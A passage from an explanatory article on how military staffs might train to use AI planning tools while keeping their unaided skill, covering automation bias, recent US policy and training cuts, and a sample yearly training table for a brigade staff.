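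AI could also play the coach or the enemy. The designers of Think Like a Commander were exploring computer tutors in 2003 as an alternative to live instructors. The Patriot course and the tutor in the Turkish trial both have the right answers in advance. A language model commenting on a captain's choice of crossing site has no answer key, so it is more useful for checking the fuel figures and generating awkward questions.

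An AI opponent could play many more games than a busy intelligence officer can, though with the usual risk that officers learn to beat the simulator. No published study has yet compared staffs that practised against an AI enemy with those that practised against an officer.

### What armies require

The nearest thing to an international rule is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what a system can and cannot do, so that they can make judgements that fit the situation and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it contains no required training hours, no test, and no provision for preserving the skill of working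 without AI.

Recent American orders have put more emphasis on using AI than on practice. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site with commercial language models, to about three million staff and offered free training in how to use it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to make AI part of their daily work. The training teaches people to operate a tool, but the declaration's clause calls for more, because someone who writes excellent prompts can still miss a bad crossing plan.

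Hegseth had also ordered cuts to compulsory training. In a memorandum of 30 September 2025, he told the armed forces to link such courses directly to fighting wars, or else merge them, hold them less often or drop them. Annual cybersecurity refreshers, for example, would become less frequent.

There is a reasonable case for cuts of this kind. Online courses take officers' time away from planning and rehearsal. Hawley and Mares, who want much longer preparation for Patriot crews, also argue that people learn most of what matters on the job. The Fort Knox captains improved within seven short exercises, so good training can be short. A course that everyone passes may also give commanders false confidence.

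The case is weaker when cuts reduce the time for guided practice. Pleban and colleagues write that the need to fill platoon posts quickly may limit how the infantry's course for new lieutenants can teach adaptability, and that one day was not enough for their method. In 2025 the editors of the Marine Corps University Press journal argued that one purpose of military education is to slow officers down and let them step back from daily operations. A school that has to save a week will find it easier to drop a discussion than a test, because it can report test scores.

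### A sample year for a brigade staff

The plan below is an illustration, not any army's programme. "Tested" means researchers have measured the performance of soldiers or officers who trained this way. "Tested elsewhere" means the evidence comes from other people or simpler tasks. "Untested" means no published trial appears to exist.

| When | Element | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end of the year, three hours each | Each officer solves a new planning problem without AI, and judges from another unit score it without names | Untested | Would show whether unaided skill has changed |
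| Every month, 90 minutes | Tactical decision game that each officer answers alone and then compares with experts' answers | Tested | Captains improved on similar problems, but nobody checked whether they commanded better |
| After every exercise | Review of successes and failures, including whether the staff or the software was right | Tested | Pooled studies and Israeli soldiers, but without the comparison with software |
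| Every planning session | Commander writes down a choice and a reason before opening the software's plans | Tested elsewhere | Members of the public and veterinary radiologists |
| Four existing planning sessions | Trainers plant errors in the software's output and reveal them in the review | Tested elsewhere | Small laboratory experiment |
| Every three months, half a day | Staff plans a crossing with paper maps and hand calculations | Untested | Studies show that unused skills fade, but not how often staffs need to practise |
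| Junior officers' study time | AI tutor that gives hints on crossing rates and fuel but withholds answers | Tested elsewhere | Turkish pupils kept pace with classmates who had only books |
| Twice a year, half a day | AI plays the enemy commander, and an intelligence officer criticises its choices | Untested | A language model's skill as an enemy commander is unproven |
| Once a year, in an existing exercise | Organisers cut the network without warning for a night | Untested | Copies the moment when a staff most needs unaided skill |

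The reviews, planted errors, written choices and network cut all fit into events that a brigade already holds. The new sessions add 18 hours of decision games, 16 of planning by hand, 8 against the AI opponent and 6 of testing. That comes to 48 hours a year for each officer, or six working days.

A commander who can spare only four days could drop the AI opponent and play the decision games every other month, which brings the total to 31 hours. The two tests, which take six hours, should stay, because without them the commander would have to judge the rest of the programme by how confident the staff felt.
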